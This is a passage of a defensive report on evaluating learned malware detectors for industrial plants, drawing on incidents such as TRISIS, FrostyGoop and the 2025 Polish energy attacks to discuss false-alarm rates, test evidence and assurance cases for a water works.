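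The rest of the intrusion was easier to detect. Idaho National Laboratory counted 41 signs that preceded the August shutdown and judged 14 of them easy to notice. They include logins to the plant's remote-access system at odd hours and traffic between the safety workstation and its controllers when nobody should have been working on them. The laboratory estimates that the plant could have understood what was happening in under ten days if staff had spotted these signs earlier. This estimate benefits from hindsight, because the analysts already knew which events mattered and did not have to separate them from harmless oddities in the same weeks.

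The company's antivirus software had flagged traffic from a password-stealing tool, Dark Reading reports. The safety controllers also raised alarms on the operators' screens while the intruders were loading their program. According to Idaho National Laboratory, operators dismissed these alarms because procedures required them to acknowledge such alarms only once a day. A more accurate detector could not have helped much if its alarms had been handled the same way.

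A much simpler control, keeping the controllers' key switches out of the "program" position, might have been enough. The hackers could overwrite only controllers whose switch was in that position, according to E&E News, an energy news service. The FBI recommends checking the switches regularly and displaying an alarm whenever one is in the "program" position.

### FrostyGoop: no heating in Lviv

In January 2024, intruders made controllers at a heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, report wrong measurements, so the heating system ran incorrectly. The attack affected more than 600 apartment buildings in sub-zero temperatures, and repairs took almost two days (Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara, 2024, *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems*). The intruders had also replaced the controllers' software with an older version that lacked the monitoring functions the company used, which made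 it harder for operators to notice and correct the fault.

A safety instrumented system would not have kept those homes warm, because it protects a boiler from overheating, usually by shutting it down. Attacks that cut off a service therefore face fewer barriers than attacks meant to cause an explosion. Likewise, at the water works, the safety system might close the chlorine valve but cannot keep water flowing to the town.

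A file scanner would not have helped, because the intruders sent the commands from their own machines and antivirus products did not yet recognise the program. A detector that learns each sensor's normal range would have received the falsified measurements, so it could have missed the attack if they looked plausible.

The commands themselves were easier to detect. Graham and colleagues list alerts for an outside device changing a controller's settings over Modbus, and for the first such change to a particular controller. Engineers can write both as fixed rules, without training a model. There was probably time to act on earlier signs too, since the intruders may have entered the network in April 2023, nine months before the heating failed.

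### Poland: the same wiper stopped at one site and not at others

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck Polish energy sites during snowstorms and low temperatures. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national incident-response team, describes the main attacks. At a large heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers, the attackers launched a wiper. Antivirus software did not detect the file, but endpoint detection and response software, which monitors programs as they run, blocked it after it had started on more than 100 machines.

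The endpoint software used canary files, decoys that no legitimate program has any reason to change. When the wiper began to overwrite them, the software raised an alert and prevented further damage. The attackers tried a slightly altered version the same day, which also failed. This is good evidence for detecting malware by its behaviour, but it supports one simple rule and is only weak evidence about neural networks.

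The attackers did more damage to field equipment, including controllers that connect 30 or more wind and solar farms to the grid operator. The operator lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska concluded that the attackers could have interrupted generation, but that losing the output of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the national grid.

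The attackers got into many of the damaged devices through accounts that still had default passwords. On one make of controller, they deleted the system's files, so there was no malware for a scanner to find. They also ran the same wiper on some farms' operator computers, where it damaged data. CERT Polska mentions no endpoint software on those computers. The large plant's success therefore depended on having such software on the machines the attackers chose, and field controllers rarely run it.

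At a smaller plant that supplies heat to 50,000 residents, the attackers stopped a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, operators began resetting the affected controllers and reloading their programs from backups while the attacker was still in the network. Because the plant had trained staff and usable backups, no customer lost heat or electricity, despite whatever the plant had failed to detect.

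Maintenance work was under way, so the plant's managers at first assumed that a contractor had made a mistake, much as engineers at Petro Rabigh had assumed a mechanical fault. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day. Its analysts found that the attacker had scanned the plant's network on Sunday 21 December, eight days before the attack, and had connected to three Siemens PLCs on Christmas Day.

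Traffic on control networks is usually regular, so a traffic detector would have had a good chance of flagging either event, though someone would still have had to distinguish it from a contractor's work. The investigation also showed the value of keeping records away from the controllers, since resetting the PLCs permanently erased their logs but the network logs survived. Schneider Electric, which made the safety controllers at Petro Rabigh, says that disconnecting the processors in June cleared their memory and left no way to tell that an attack had caused the fault.

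### Siemens controllers: preparation for an attack

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies warned of an active threat to Siemens S7 controllers, a widely used family of PLCs. Their joint advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, 2026), says attackers are using AI to write programs that can read and change a controller's memory, and are disguising the programs as monitoring tools. The agencies think the attackers are probably exploring targets and preparing for later disruption. The advisory does not report any physical damage.

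If intruders interfere with interlocks or emergency shutdown systems, they could interrupt public services, damage equipment and injure people. The targeted device models include safety controllers from the same product family as the ordinary PLCs, so in a plant that uses both, one weakness may affect two barriers the plant had counted separately.

File scanners may struggle with these tools because AI helps attackers produce new versions quickly. According to the NSA, the tools also contain an openly available library that legitimate software can use, so a learned detector could mistake the tools for legitimate software, or the reverse.

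The advisory recommends looking for connections to PLCs from machines other than engineering workstations, and for changes made outside maintenance hours or without a matching work order. A traffic detector could learn the first two patterns, but it could not check for a work order without the plant's maintenance records. At the water works, a night-time change to the pump's program could be an attack or an emergency repair, and a phone call might establish which.

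### Ten real alarms among a thousand false ones

A detector sensitive enough to flag a night-time connection will also flag many harmless ones. Suppose a site has a million flows a day, ten of them malicious, and its detector has a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Both figures would look excellent in a published test, but the detector would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day.

The detector catches 0.99 × 10, or 9.9, of the malicious flows on an average day. It also flags 0.001 × 999,990, or about 1,000, of the benign ones. Its precision is

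9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

so about 99 alarms in every 100 are false. In a test with equal numbers of malicious and benign flows, the same detector would have a precision of 99.9%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used this kind of reasoning to argue that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. Axelsson (2000) gives a medical example. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test for it is 99% accurate, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people far outnumber ill ones.

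Improving recall hardly helps in the example, because even perfect recall would add only one real alarm every ten days. To make half of the alarms real, the designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to about one benign flow in 100,000. At five minutes per alarm, checking the original detector's alarms would take 84 hours a day, more than ten people could do in eight-hour shifts.

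The problem may be less severe than it looks. Many false alarms may share a cause, such as a vendor's new maintenance tool, so an analyst can dismiss them together. If the ten malicious flows come from one infection, the plant needs to catch only one of them. A stricter detector that caught each flow with a probability of 40%, independently of the others, would have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.6¹⁰) of catching at least one.

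But flows from the same program tend to look alike, so a detector is more likely to catch nearly all or nearly none. The argument works better for an intrusion with many different steps, such as the one at Petro Rabigh, where a detector could miss most of the signs and still catch one.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Standard decision theory offers a way to choose the threshold. Let *p* be the probability that an item is malicious, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. If the detector passes the item, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. If it raises an alarm, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*, assuming that an alarm on real malware prevents the whole loss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

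(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a false alarm costs $500 and a miss costs $5 million, the threshold is 500 ÷ 5,000,500, or about 0.0001, so the plant should investigate anything with at least a one in 10,000 chance of being malicious. If a miss costs $938,000, the amount Petro Rabigh lost in August 2017, the threshold is about 0.0005, although that sum excludes the June outage and the accident that might have happened.

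The alarm threshold also depends on the plant's other barriers. If a successful attack on the chlorine line would cost $5 million but the remaining barriers would stop 99 attacks out of 100, the expected cost of a miss is $50,000 and the threshold is about 0.01, a hundred times higher than it would be without them. If the detector is meant to catch malware that disables those barriers, the plant should use the full $5 million as the cost of a miss. The threshold for traffic to the safety controllers should therefore be lower than the threshold for traffic from a security camera.

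The formula also assumes that each missed item causes a separate loss, which is wrong for network traffic. Suppose the site with a million flows a day has one serious infection a year. A thousand false alarms a day at $500 each would cost about $180 million a year to prevent a $5 million loss. The plant would break even at 10,000 false alarms a year, or about 27 a day. If other barriers reduce the expected loss to $50,000, it would break even at 100 false alarms a year, or about two a week.

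An alarm also does not always prevent the whole loss. At Petro Rabigh, staff saw alarms but the attack continued. If staff act in time on only one real alarm in ten, an alarm prevents a tenth of the loss on average, and the threshold in the first example rises from 0.0001 to about 0.001.

### Scores that mean what they say

The threshold of 0.0001 applies to a probability, but a detector's score usually isn't one. If a score is calibrated, about one in 100 items that score 0.01 are malicious. Scores often fit the training data but not the plant, because malware is far more common in the training data.

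The correction uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. Suppose a detector was trained on equal numbers of malicious and benign flows, and its scores are calibrated for that mix. A flow that scores 0.9 then has odds of 9 to 1 of being malicious. If only one flow in 100,000 is malicious at the plant, the odds shrink by a factor of about 100,000, to 0.00009, which is just below the threshold of 0.0001.

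On the raw scale, the right threshold in this case is about 0.91. If an engineer entered 0.0001 instead, almost every flow would trigger an alarm.

This correction assumes that malicious and benign flows at the plant look like those in the training data, but the tests on new networks give little reason to expect that. The result is also very difficult to check directly, because only about ten of every 100,000 flows with a true probability of 0.0001 would be malicious, and someone would have to label all 100,000 to find out whether the detector's estimate was roughly right. For most plants, the formula is more useful for showing which costs matter than for setting a threshold to four decimal places.

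### When nobody can check every alarm

At a threshold of 0.0001, the least certain alarms will be false 9,999 times out of 10,000. Each may still be worth a $500 check, but the formula assumes that staff can check every alarm equally carefully. In practice, each extra alarm takes attention from the others.

Suppose the site with a thousand false alarms a day has people to check 50 alarms. If they pick 50 at random, they will find on average about half of one real alarm a day, so the effective recall is about 5%. Now suppose the engineers raise the threshold until recall drops to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 0.004%. The detector then raises six real alarms and 40 false ones a day. Staff can check all 46, so they find 12 times as many malicious flows with a detector that looks much worse on paper. (The second pair of rates is invented too.)

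Checking only the 50 highest-scoring alarms has much the same effect as raising the threshold. With either method, the number of alarms that staff can check often matters more than how much worse a missed infection is than a false alarm. A water works with two operators on shift might start with a limit of two or three alarms a day and measure the detector's recall at that setting.

Too many false alarms can also make operators dismiss a real one, even when they check it. The UT Austin lecture *Intrusion Detection* warns that frequent false alarms can lead people to disable or ignore a detector. Operators at Petro Rabigh dismissed alarms from the equipment meant to prevent explosions, but the once-a-day rule explains this at least as well as fatigue from too many alarms does.

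*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for responding to alarms, because acting on every alarm is expensive when few users are hackers and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. Waiting for a second sign suits intrusions like those in Poland or Lviv, which developed over days or months. It would be a poor choice for a wiper, which can destroy a computer's files before anyone can respond to the first alarm.

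### Letting the detector act by itself

Speed is the main argument for an automatic response. At the large Polish heat and power plant, nobody could have stopped the wiper by hand on more than 100 machines. The endpoint software could act safely because a program that overwrites a decoy file is almost certainly malware, and stopping that program does not stop anything else.

Stopping the process is much riskier. If a detector shuts down the pumps at the waterworks, the pressure in the mains may drop, and dirty water can seep in through leaks. An abrupt stop can also send a pressure surge through the pipes. An unnecessary shutdown of a district heating system in January would leave customers without heat, much as the attackers did in Lviv. Restarting can be dangerous too. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, happened while workers were restarting a unit.

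A safety instrumented system stops the process when it measures a danger, such as too much chlorine, whereas a malware detector set to stop the process automatically would do so when it flags suspected malware, often while the process is running normally. Engineers design the safety system's shutdown for a particular hazard, but a detector might trigger a stop at any moment, including halfway through a step that the process must complete.

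Different responses therefore need different thresholds. The table uses the cost formula with a miss at $5 million and invented costs for the mistakes.

| Response at the water works | Cost if the alarm is false | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a new file on the site server until someone checks it | $50 | 0.00001 |
| Call an engineer | $500 | 0.0001 |
| Cut the vendor's remote access | $5,000 | 0.001 |
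| Stop the pumps | $500,000 | 0.09 |

The table is simplified in treating every response as preventing the same loss. Holding a file, for example, does not stop an intruder who has a stolen password. If an unnecessary stop could hurt as many people as the attack, the threshold rises to 0.5, and the plant would still stop its pumps when an infection was only about as likely as not.

The volume of traffic makes such precision hard to achieve. At a million flows a day, a detector could make only one mistake in 3.65 billion flows if it were to cause no more than one false shutdown in ten years. The detector in the earlier example would trigger about a thousand shutdowns a day. An intruder who found out which traffic triggers a shutdown could also send it deliberately, causing a shutdown without access to the PLC.

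It is more sensible to let a detector block things the process can do without, such as a new file or an unexpected remote session, and to leave the decision about the pumps to an operator. The plant should also plan how to run the pumps by hand, because disconnecting a suspect workstation to stop an intruder may also remove the operators' screen.

### Detectors that miss the same things

A second detector could reduce misses. If each detector misses 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, both would miss only 1% of attacks (10% × 10%). A third such detector would reduce this to 0.1%.

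Now suppose that 8% of attacks are of a kind that neither detector can recognise. Each detector must then miss about 2.2% of the remaining attacks to miss 10% overall. Both miss 2.2% × 2.2% of that remainder, or about 0.04% of all attacks, plus the whole 8%. The pair therefore misses 8.04% of attacks instead of 1%. A third detector with the same blind spot would lower this only to about 8.00%.

Many products can miss the same malware at once, as happened with FrostyGoop, which none of the products on VirusTotal flagged. If 50 products had each had an independent 10% chance of flagging it, there would have been a more than 99% chance that at least one did. It is much more likely that they all lacked whatever was needed to recognise the program.

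Learned detectors can miss the same malware for several reasons. Many train on the same few public collections, where labels often come from counting how many other products flag a sample, so one product's mistakes can end up in another's training data. Detectors may also use the same measurements. Hakim and colleagues tested a decision tree and a fully connected network, which work quite differently, but the two models' results agreed so closely on the researchers' own dataset that running both would have added almost nothing there.

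Running two detectors can also add false alarms. If the plant responds when either detector raises an alarm, two detectors that each make 1,000 unrelated false alarms a day produce nearly 2,000. If it responds only to alarms that both raise, unrelated false alarms drop to about one a day, but the pair misses every infection that either one misses. False alarms can be correlated too. For example, both detectors may flag the same update to the PLC maker's software.

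A second detector helps most when it uses different evidence. At the large Polish plant, the antivirus software scanned the wiper's file and missed it, while the endpoint software reacted to what the wiper did. At the water works, a file scanner on the engineering workstation and a tap next to the PLC would make a similar pair. If the scanner missed a new program, the tap could still detect an unusual command from it. An intruder who uses the engineer's software during working hours might get past both, but a chlorine meter with no network connection could still show an operator that the dose is too high.

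## What evidence can support a claim of reliability

A vendor may tell a water works that its detector catches 99.9% of malware. Whether tests can support that figure depends largely on how many independent tests the vendor ran. A vendor can run thousands of tests on common malware, but there are too few examples of malware written to manipulate industrial equipment to support such a figure.

### How much a perfect score proves

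Suppose a detector with a true miss rate of *p* is tested on *n* malicious samples. If the results are independent, meaning a miss on one sample does not make a miss on another more or less likely, the chance of catching every sample is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A detector that misses one sample in 100 therefore has about a 37% chance of a perfect score on 100 samples.

Statisticians usually ask how high the miss rate could be before a perfect score had less than a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

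*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a detector misses none of *n* independent malicious samples, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/*n* for large *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no misses in 300 samples, the bound is about 1%. Showing that a detector misses fewer than one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such samples without a miss.

If the detector misses one sample, the number needed rises to about 4,700. A vendor that adds the missed sample to the training data needs fresh samples for the next test. A perfect score on the old ones would be weak evidence, because the detector has now been trained on the only one it missed.

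A detector that caught all nine industrial malware programs on Wylie's list could still miss up to about 28% of such programs, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/9) = 0.28). This bound holds only if the vendor kept all nine out of the training data, which is unlikely for such famous samples. Two of them, CRASHOVERRIDE and Industroyer2, share code, so the nine tests are closer to eight independent ones, which raises the bound to 31%.

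The nine also include only programs that somebody found and recognised. The Hacker News (2026) describes fast16, sabotage malware from 2005 that went undocumented until researchers at the security company SentinelOne published a report on it in April 2026. It tampered with high-precision calculation software so that a whole facility would get the same wrong results, though it may not meet Wylie's definition. If the programs that stay hidden are harder for detectors to recognise, the true miss rate could be higher than 28%.

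A tester could lengthen the list by loosening the definition to include programs such as IOControl, a Linux backdoor that infected fuel-management devices. Wylie leaves it out because it has no code for working with industrial equipment. The tester could also add broken programs such as ZionSiphon, but Dragos estimates that making ZionSiphon work would take months of research and probably a break-in at the target plant. Detecting it is therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch a program whose author had done that research.

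Common malware is more plentiful than purpose-built industrial malware. *Industrial malware falls globally but East Asia climbs* (IntelFusions, 2026) reports that the security company Kaspersky blocked malware from 10,904 families on industrial computers between April and June 2026. A figure such as 99.9% can therefore describe how well a detector handles common malware on plant computers, but nobody has enough samples to support that figure for purpose-built industrial malware.

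### The standard that safety equipment has to meet

Functional safety engineering covers equipment that must act to prevent an accident. It grades protective functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that rarely has to act, such as a cut-out on a chlorine line, each level sets the highest acceptable chance that the function fails when needed. The table also gives the number of independent tests without a failure needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the function meets that limit.

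| Level | Highest chance of failure when needed | Tests without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Even the lowest level is hard to reach for a detector that faces unfamiliar attacks. The best of Zaro's detectors failed about one time in four on unseen malware families in office-type traffic, and Kus and colleagues found far worse results for some attack types in industrial data. Nine industrial programs are also too few to show a failure rate of no more than one in ten, because that requires 29 programs.

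To establish a safety function's level, engineers combine test runs with failure records from thousands of identical valves and switches, strict design rules, and tests of each installed device at set intervals to find hidden faults. A learned detector has no comparable history, and whatever history it has no longer applies once it is retrained. If a vendor showed in January that a model missed fewer than one sample in 1,000, that result would not apply to the retrained model that replaced it in June.

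### Attackers do not pick their malware at random

The 3 ÷ *n* rule assumes that each test is an independent draw from the same pool as future attacks. Malware collections violate this assumption even when attackers make no effort to evade the detector. Suppose a test set has 3,000 files in 30 families of 100 variants each, and the detector catches all or none of each family. The test then has only 30 independent results, and a perfect score gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the miss rate instead of 0.1%.

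Families cause trouble even when they are less uniform than that. Survey statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of items in each group and *r*, from 0 to 1, measures how alike the results within a group are. With *m* = 100 and *r* = 0.5, the divisor is 50.5, so 3,000 files count as about 59 independent files and the bound is about 5%. Traffic has the same problem, so a tester should count each campaign as one test, as Campos did.

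A detector is much less reliable against an attacker who can choose the input. A stuck valve fails without regard to the safety system, but a malware author can try one version after another against a copy of the detector and release the first that gets through. If the detector misses one version in 1,000, and the versions are independent, the chance that at least one of 3,000 gets through is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 95%. The attacker therefore needs about as many attempts as the 3,000 clean tests a vendor needs to support a claim of that miss rate. Against this attacker, the detector's miss rate is close to 100%, although its average miss rate is still 0.1%.

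This kind of search takes less effort now that attackers use AI to write their tools, as the NSA described in its warning about Siemens controllers. Persistent attackers revise their tools anyway. Wylie reports that the intruders in Saudi Arabia loaded several versions of TRISIS onto workstations during one intrusion.

To search for malware that a detector misses, an attacker needs a copy of the detector or some other way to find out what it flags. A vendor can make this harder by keeping the model on its own servers and limiting how many files a customer can submit. Many botnet operators attack every device they can reach and have little reason to tailor a program to one utility. For their malware, a miss rate measured on recent samples is a reasonable forecast for the next few months.

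The measured rate may not apply at all to a targeted intrusion. SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* finds that new malware families did not define the most consequential activity of 2025, and that intruders showed patience and an understanding of the industrial process. Testing a detector on more malicious files does not show whether it would catch an intruder who uses the plant's own software.

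### Stages of testing, from stored files to the live plant

CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to test an AI system on dedicated test equipment, make the tests more realistic as the system matures, and only then try it in production. A vendor can run the early stages on stored data before the plant buys anything.

The cheapest stage is a split by date, which trains the detector on data from before a cut-off and tests it on data from after, following the TESSERACT rules described earlier. A buyer can't assume that a published score follows them. *Impact of "TESSERACT"* (McFadden, Kan and colleagues, 2024) counted 415 citations of the original work, but listed only 27 papers that had corrected both for dates and for the share of malware. Many of the other citations come from surveys and theses, so 27 out of 415 isn't the proportion of studies that follow the rules. The same paper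 explains that TESSERACT leaves rejected items out of the performance score and reports their number separately, so a buyer should ask for both figures.

Dates in malware collections are unreliable, so a plant could ask for a stricter test. The vendor hands over a sealed copy of the model in January, and in July somebody tests that copy on malware discovered since, which the vendor cannot have used for training. The result shows how fast the detector's performance declined over six months on malware found in that time, but not how it will perform on a family that appears in August.

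Recordings from a second site show whether the detector relies on quirks of the first. The sample size in such a test is the number of plants, even if each plant supplies millions of connections. By the same formula, a detector that works at three new plants out of three could still fail at up to 63% of plants. Showing that it fails at fewer than one in ten would take tests at 29 plants without a failure, and no study described so far comes near that number. A failure at the second site is much more informative, because it refutes the claim that the detector works at every plant.

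Testing on a natural mix of malicious and benign samples shows how much work the alarms will cause. The plant can calculate precision for its own base rate from the recall and the false-alarm rate, so the vendor does not need a new dataset. Natural rates vary by region. Kaspersky's products blocked something malicious on 19.15% of industrial computers in the second quarter of 2026, but IntelFusions gives regional figures from 8.1% in Northern Europe to 27.9% in Africa.

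Suppose a plant has five Windows computers that together receive 5,000 new files a quarter, and each affected computer gets one malicious file. A detector with a recall of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would raise about five false alarms a quarter. About one alarm in 13 would be real at Kaspersky's rate of affected computers for Northern Europe, and about one in five at its rate for Africa. Kaspersky's figures count only what its products blocked, so the true rates are probably higher. The calculation adds no information about how much malware the detector misses.

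Leaving whole malware families out of training is the best way to test, on stored data, how a detector handles unfamiliar malware. Thousands of families have been found on industrial computers, so a vendor could hold out 300 and report how many the detector caught. The result applies to new families that resemble typical malware, such as a new botnet or another ransomware group. For purpose-built industrial malware, the vendor can hold out each of the nine families in turn, but even if the detector catches all nine, the upper bound on its miss rate is still 28%.

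### Simulated infections on a test rig

For the more realistic stage, CISA suggests hardware in the loop, which means connecting real control equipment to a simulated process. The water works could build a rig from a spare PLC of the same model, a copy of the pump program, and a PC that calculates the tank level and chlorine concentration and sends them to the PLC as if they came from sensors. The rig would also include a copy of the engineering workstation and the detector, and would have no connection to the real plant.

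The engineers can test the detector without live malware. They can write harmless programs that scan the network for open ports, overwrite decoy files, or change a set point over Modbus from a machine that has no legitimate reason to do so. They can also replay recorded botnet traffic. ZionSiphon would be a poor choice because it does not work.

Engineers can use a test rig to test parts of the system that a collection of files can't. They can time how long it takes from a forged command to an operator's phone call, and check whether the PLC's cycle time changes when they crash the detector or flood it with traffic. They can also find out whether an operator who gets an alarm at night knows what to do.

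Running one script 29 times shows only that the detector and the staff handle that script reliably. A claim about attacks in general would need 29 attacks that differ in the ways that matter, and the engineers can simulate only attacks they have thought of. The plant can partly address this by hiring testers, giving them a copy of the detector and letting them choose their own inputs, as a real attacker would. The testers measure the effort needed to evade the detector, such as two days to get a forged command past it unnoticed. This effort is not a probability, but the plant can use it to judge what kind of attacker the detector might stop.

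### Shadow mode on live data

Shadow mode, in which nobody acts on the detector's output, is the only stage that shows how well the detector works on the plant's traffic. The trial should last long enough to include the events most likely to cause errors, such as a vendor's maintenance visit, the monthly compliance report and a firmware update. CISA recommends logging the inputs and outputs of AI components with timestamps, which lets an engineer compare every alarm with the maintenance log.

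Four weeks without a false alarm would be a good result, but the true rate could still be as high as about three in four weeks, or one every nine days. False alarms also cluster, for example around contractor visits, so a quiet month may only mean that no contractor came.

Missed infections take far longer to measure than false alarms. At a site with one serious infection a year, a four-week trial has about a 7% chance of including one, and if the detector missed it, staff might never find out. Collecting 29 such infections would take 29 years. The plant can get test cases sooner by sending the rig's harmless test programs past the detector during the trial, but only those that cannot affect a real controller.

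The rule that nobody acts on the shadow detector's alerts needs an exception. If the detector reports that an unknown machine is rewriting the PLC's program, someone should look. A sensible arrangement is for one engineer to read the log each day, while the operators on shift do not see it and work as usual.

### Published assurance cases for learned components

None of these stages can show that a detector will catch the next attack, but a plant can use the evidence to support a more modest claim. It can make that claim in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. Whoever writes the case breaks the main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for a test, a record or an inspection to support it.

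The best-developed published examples for learned components come from vehicles and other autonomous machines. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method called AMLAS. The method has six stages, from defining what the component must do to checking it after installation, and provides a template argument for each.

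Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) used AMLAS in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* to build a complete safety case for the machine-learning component that recognises pedestrians in SMIRK, an emergency braking system. They published both the system and the safety case. The claim is deliberately limited, since SMIRK is a demonstrator that runs in a simulator and the case covers a minimal set of driving conditions.

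That restraint is worth copying, but the examples do not extend to malware detectors. A developer of a pedestrian detector can list the relevant conditions, such as light and distance, and test across them, because pedestrians do not change to evade the camera. Nobody can list the conditions that a future attacker will create. A case for a malware detector is therefore stronger if the plant's safety does not depend on what the detector catches.

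### A short case for the water works

The detector in this example monitors a copy of the traffic next to the PLC that controls the pump and the chlorine dosing. The main claim is that the detector advises the operators and the plant stays safe if the detector raises no alarm. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | When the sub-claim lapses |
|---|---|---|
| The detector cannot change or delay the process | The tap can't send anything; the PLC's cycle time stays the same when engineers crash the detector on the rig | Someone connects the detector to a controller or gives it an automatic response |
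| Chlorine stays within limits with the detector off | A hard-wired cut-out works in 29 tests out of 29; operators run dosing by hand for a full shift | A cut-out test fails, or someone moves the cut-out into the PLC's program |
| Staff can check every alarm | Shadow mode produces at most two alarms a day over three months, including a maintenance visit | The average rises above three a day for a week |
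| The detector flags port scans and changes to the PLC from unfamiliar machines | Simulated attacks on the rig, each in several forms | A simulated attack passes without an alarm |
| Staff notice if the detector stops | A daily harmless test message raises an alarm | Two test messages in a row raise none |

The second row matters most for safety, and the plant can collect the evidence itself. Testing the cut-out once a month would take almost two and a half years to reach 29 tests, and even then would only support a failure rate of one in ten. The manufacturer's failure records can supply much of the missing evidence, because a switch in this plant fails for much the same reasons as the same switch elsewhere. The cut-out must be separate from the PLC, so that an intruder who reprograms the PLC cannot tamper with the cut-out.

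Writing the argument down also exposes a gap, because shutting off the chlorine prevents an overdose but leaves the water undisinfected. The case therefore needs another sub-claim, supported by a low-chlorine alarm that doesn't depend on the PLC, a limit on how long the plant may keep supplying water, and a plan for warning customers. The July 2026 attacks led to boil-water notices and manual operation, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*, so the plant should expect to use that plan.

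Some events should trigger a review of the detector even if it seems to be working. These include a rise in rejected items and planned changes such as new firmware, a replacement PLC or a new maintenance company. If the detector averages three rejections a week and rejections are independent, a week with eight or more would happen by chance about once in 84 weeks, so eight is a reasonable trigger. The plant should also ask the vendor to test the installed model whenever someone publishes details of new industrial malware.

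CISA advises operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. At the water works, the fallback would be a short list of fixed rules, such as an alert for any change to the PLC from a machine other than the engineering workstation. These rules should run all the time, so that they still work when the learned detector is switched off. If a faulty update prompted the switch to the fallback, engineers can also restore the previous model.

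Each review needs a date and a named person. If the detector goes live in the June maintenance window, the plant could review the case in December and every six months after that. It could also review the case within a week of any trigger. CISA recommends regular sessions that include the vendor and the operators, but the plant manager should sign the result, because the vendor has a stake in it. If nobody has renewed the case after a year, it should expire, and the detector's alarms should go back to shadow mode.

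This case does not show that the detector is worth having. A detector that never raised an alarm except for the test message would satisfy most of the table. Only the sub-claim about port scans and PLC changes concerns usefulness, and fixed rules might catch the same events. If the rules catch them on the rig, the plant has little reason to pay for the learned detector. The case also gives no support for removing other protections, or for delaying the disconnection of a cellular modem because the detector is monitoring it.

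### Whether the case becomes paperwork

The strongest evidence that safety cases can do harm comes from aviation. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the aircraft's safety case, finished the year before, had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people who prepared it had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for decades, and looked for documents to confirm this.

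With a malware detector, a vendor that has a high test score and a plant that has had no known infection can both make the same mistake of collecting evidence for a conclusion they already hold. A small utility might also buy a ready-made case for the detector's reliability with its own name filled in. The document would satisfy an auditor, but the utility would perhaps be less inclined to check its chlorine cut-out.

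The Haddon-Cave review recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, proportionate to the risk, and written by the people who operate the equipment. For the water works, that could mean two pages that an operator can read in ten minutes. The table also lists an event that would invalidate each sub-claim, which makes it harder to keep the document while ignoring what happens at the plant.

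This reply is only partly convincing, because a busy manager can neglect a two-page document as easily as a long one. It helps to have someone from outside the project try to break the argument, for instance by switching the detector off without warning and timing how long the staff take to notice. If nobody notices for a week, the plant should withdraw the sub-claim that day, even if an inspection is due. If it doesn't, the objection holds for that plant, and the staff time would be better spent on testing the cut-out.

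## What standards, regulators and buyers ask for

None of the main standards for industrial security or functional safety states how many infections a malware detector may miss. Government guidance tells operators to find this out themselves, and EU law mostly covers the security of the detector itself. A small utility writing its own assurance case therefore has to get the figures from the vendor, preferably before signing a contract.

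### Advice from nine agencies

The fullest official advice on AI in industrial plants is the December 2025 guidance by CISA and eight partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Most of its examples concern running the process, such as predicting when a generator will fail. It also lists threat detection as a use of AI on the business network, where software can analyse plant and office data together.

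The agencies want operators to ask first whether an established tool would meet the need. NSA (2025) summarises the advice as integrating AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. For malware, the established tools are allowlists, firewall rules and fixed alerts, so a vendor should have to show what its product catches that they miss.

If the plant goes ahead, the agencies call it vital to know how the system can go wrong, including how many misses and false alarms to expect and how false alarms compare in number with real detections. But they set no limit on these errors. Their worked example, a system that predicts generator failures, has firm targets for warning time (30 days ahead), network use (at most 80% of bandwidth) and downtime (25% less), but requires only that wrong alarms be "rare" and give the operator enough context to act on.

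If a plant relies on the vendor's tests instead of running its own staged tests, the agencies advise it to ask which operating systems and protocols the vendor's tests covered. A detector tested only on current versions of Windows may behave differently on a twelve-year-old operator screen.

Logs of the AI's inputs and outputs should identify the AI separately from people and ordinary machine accounts. If a detector cuts off a maintenance company's session, an investigator can then tell that no engineer did it. Operators should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems and include AI failures in their emergency plans.

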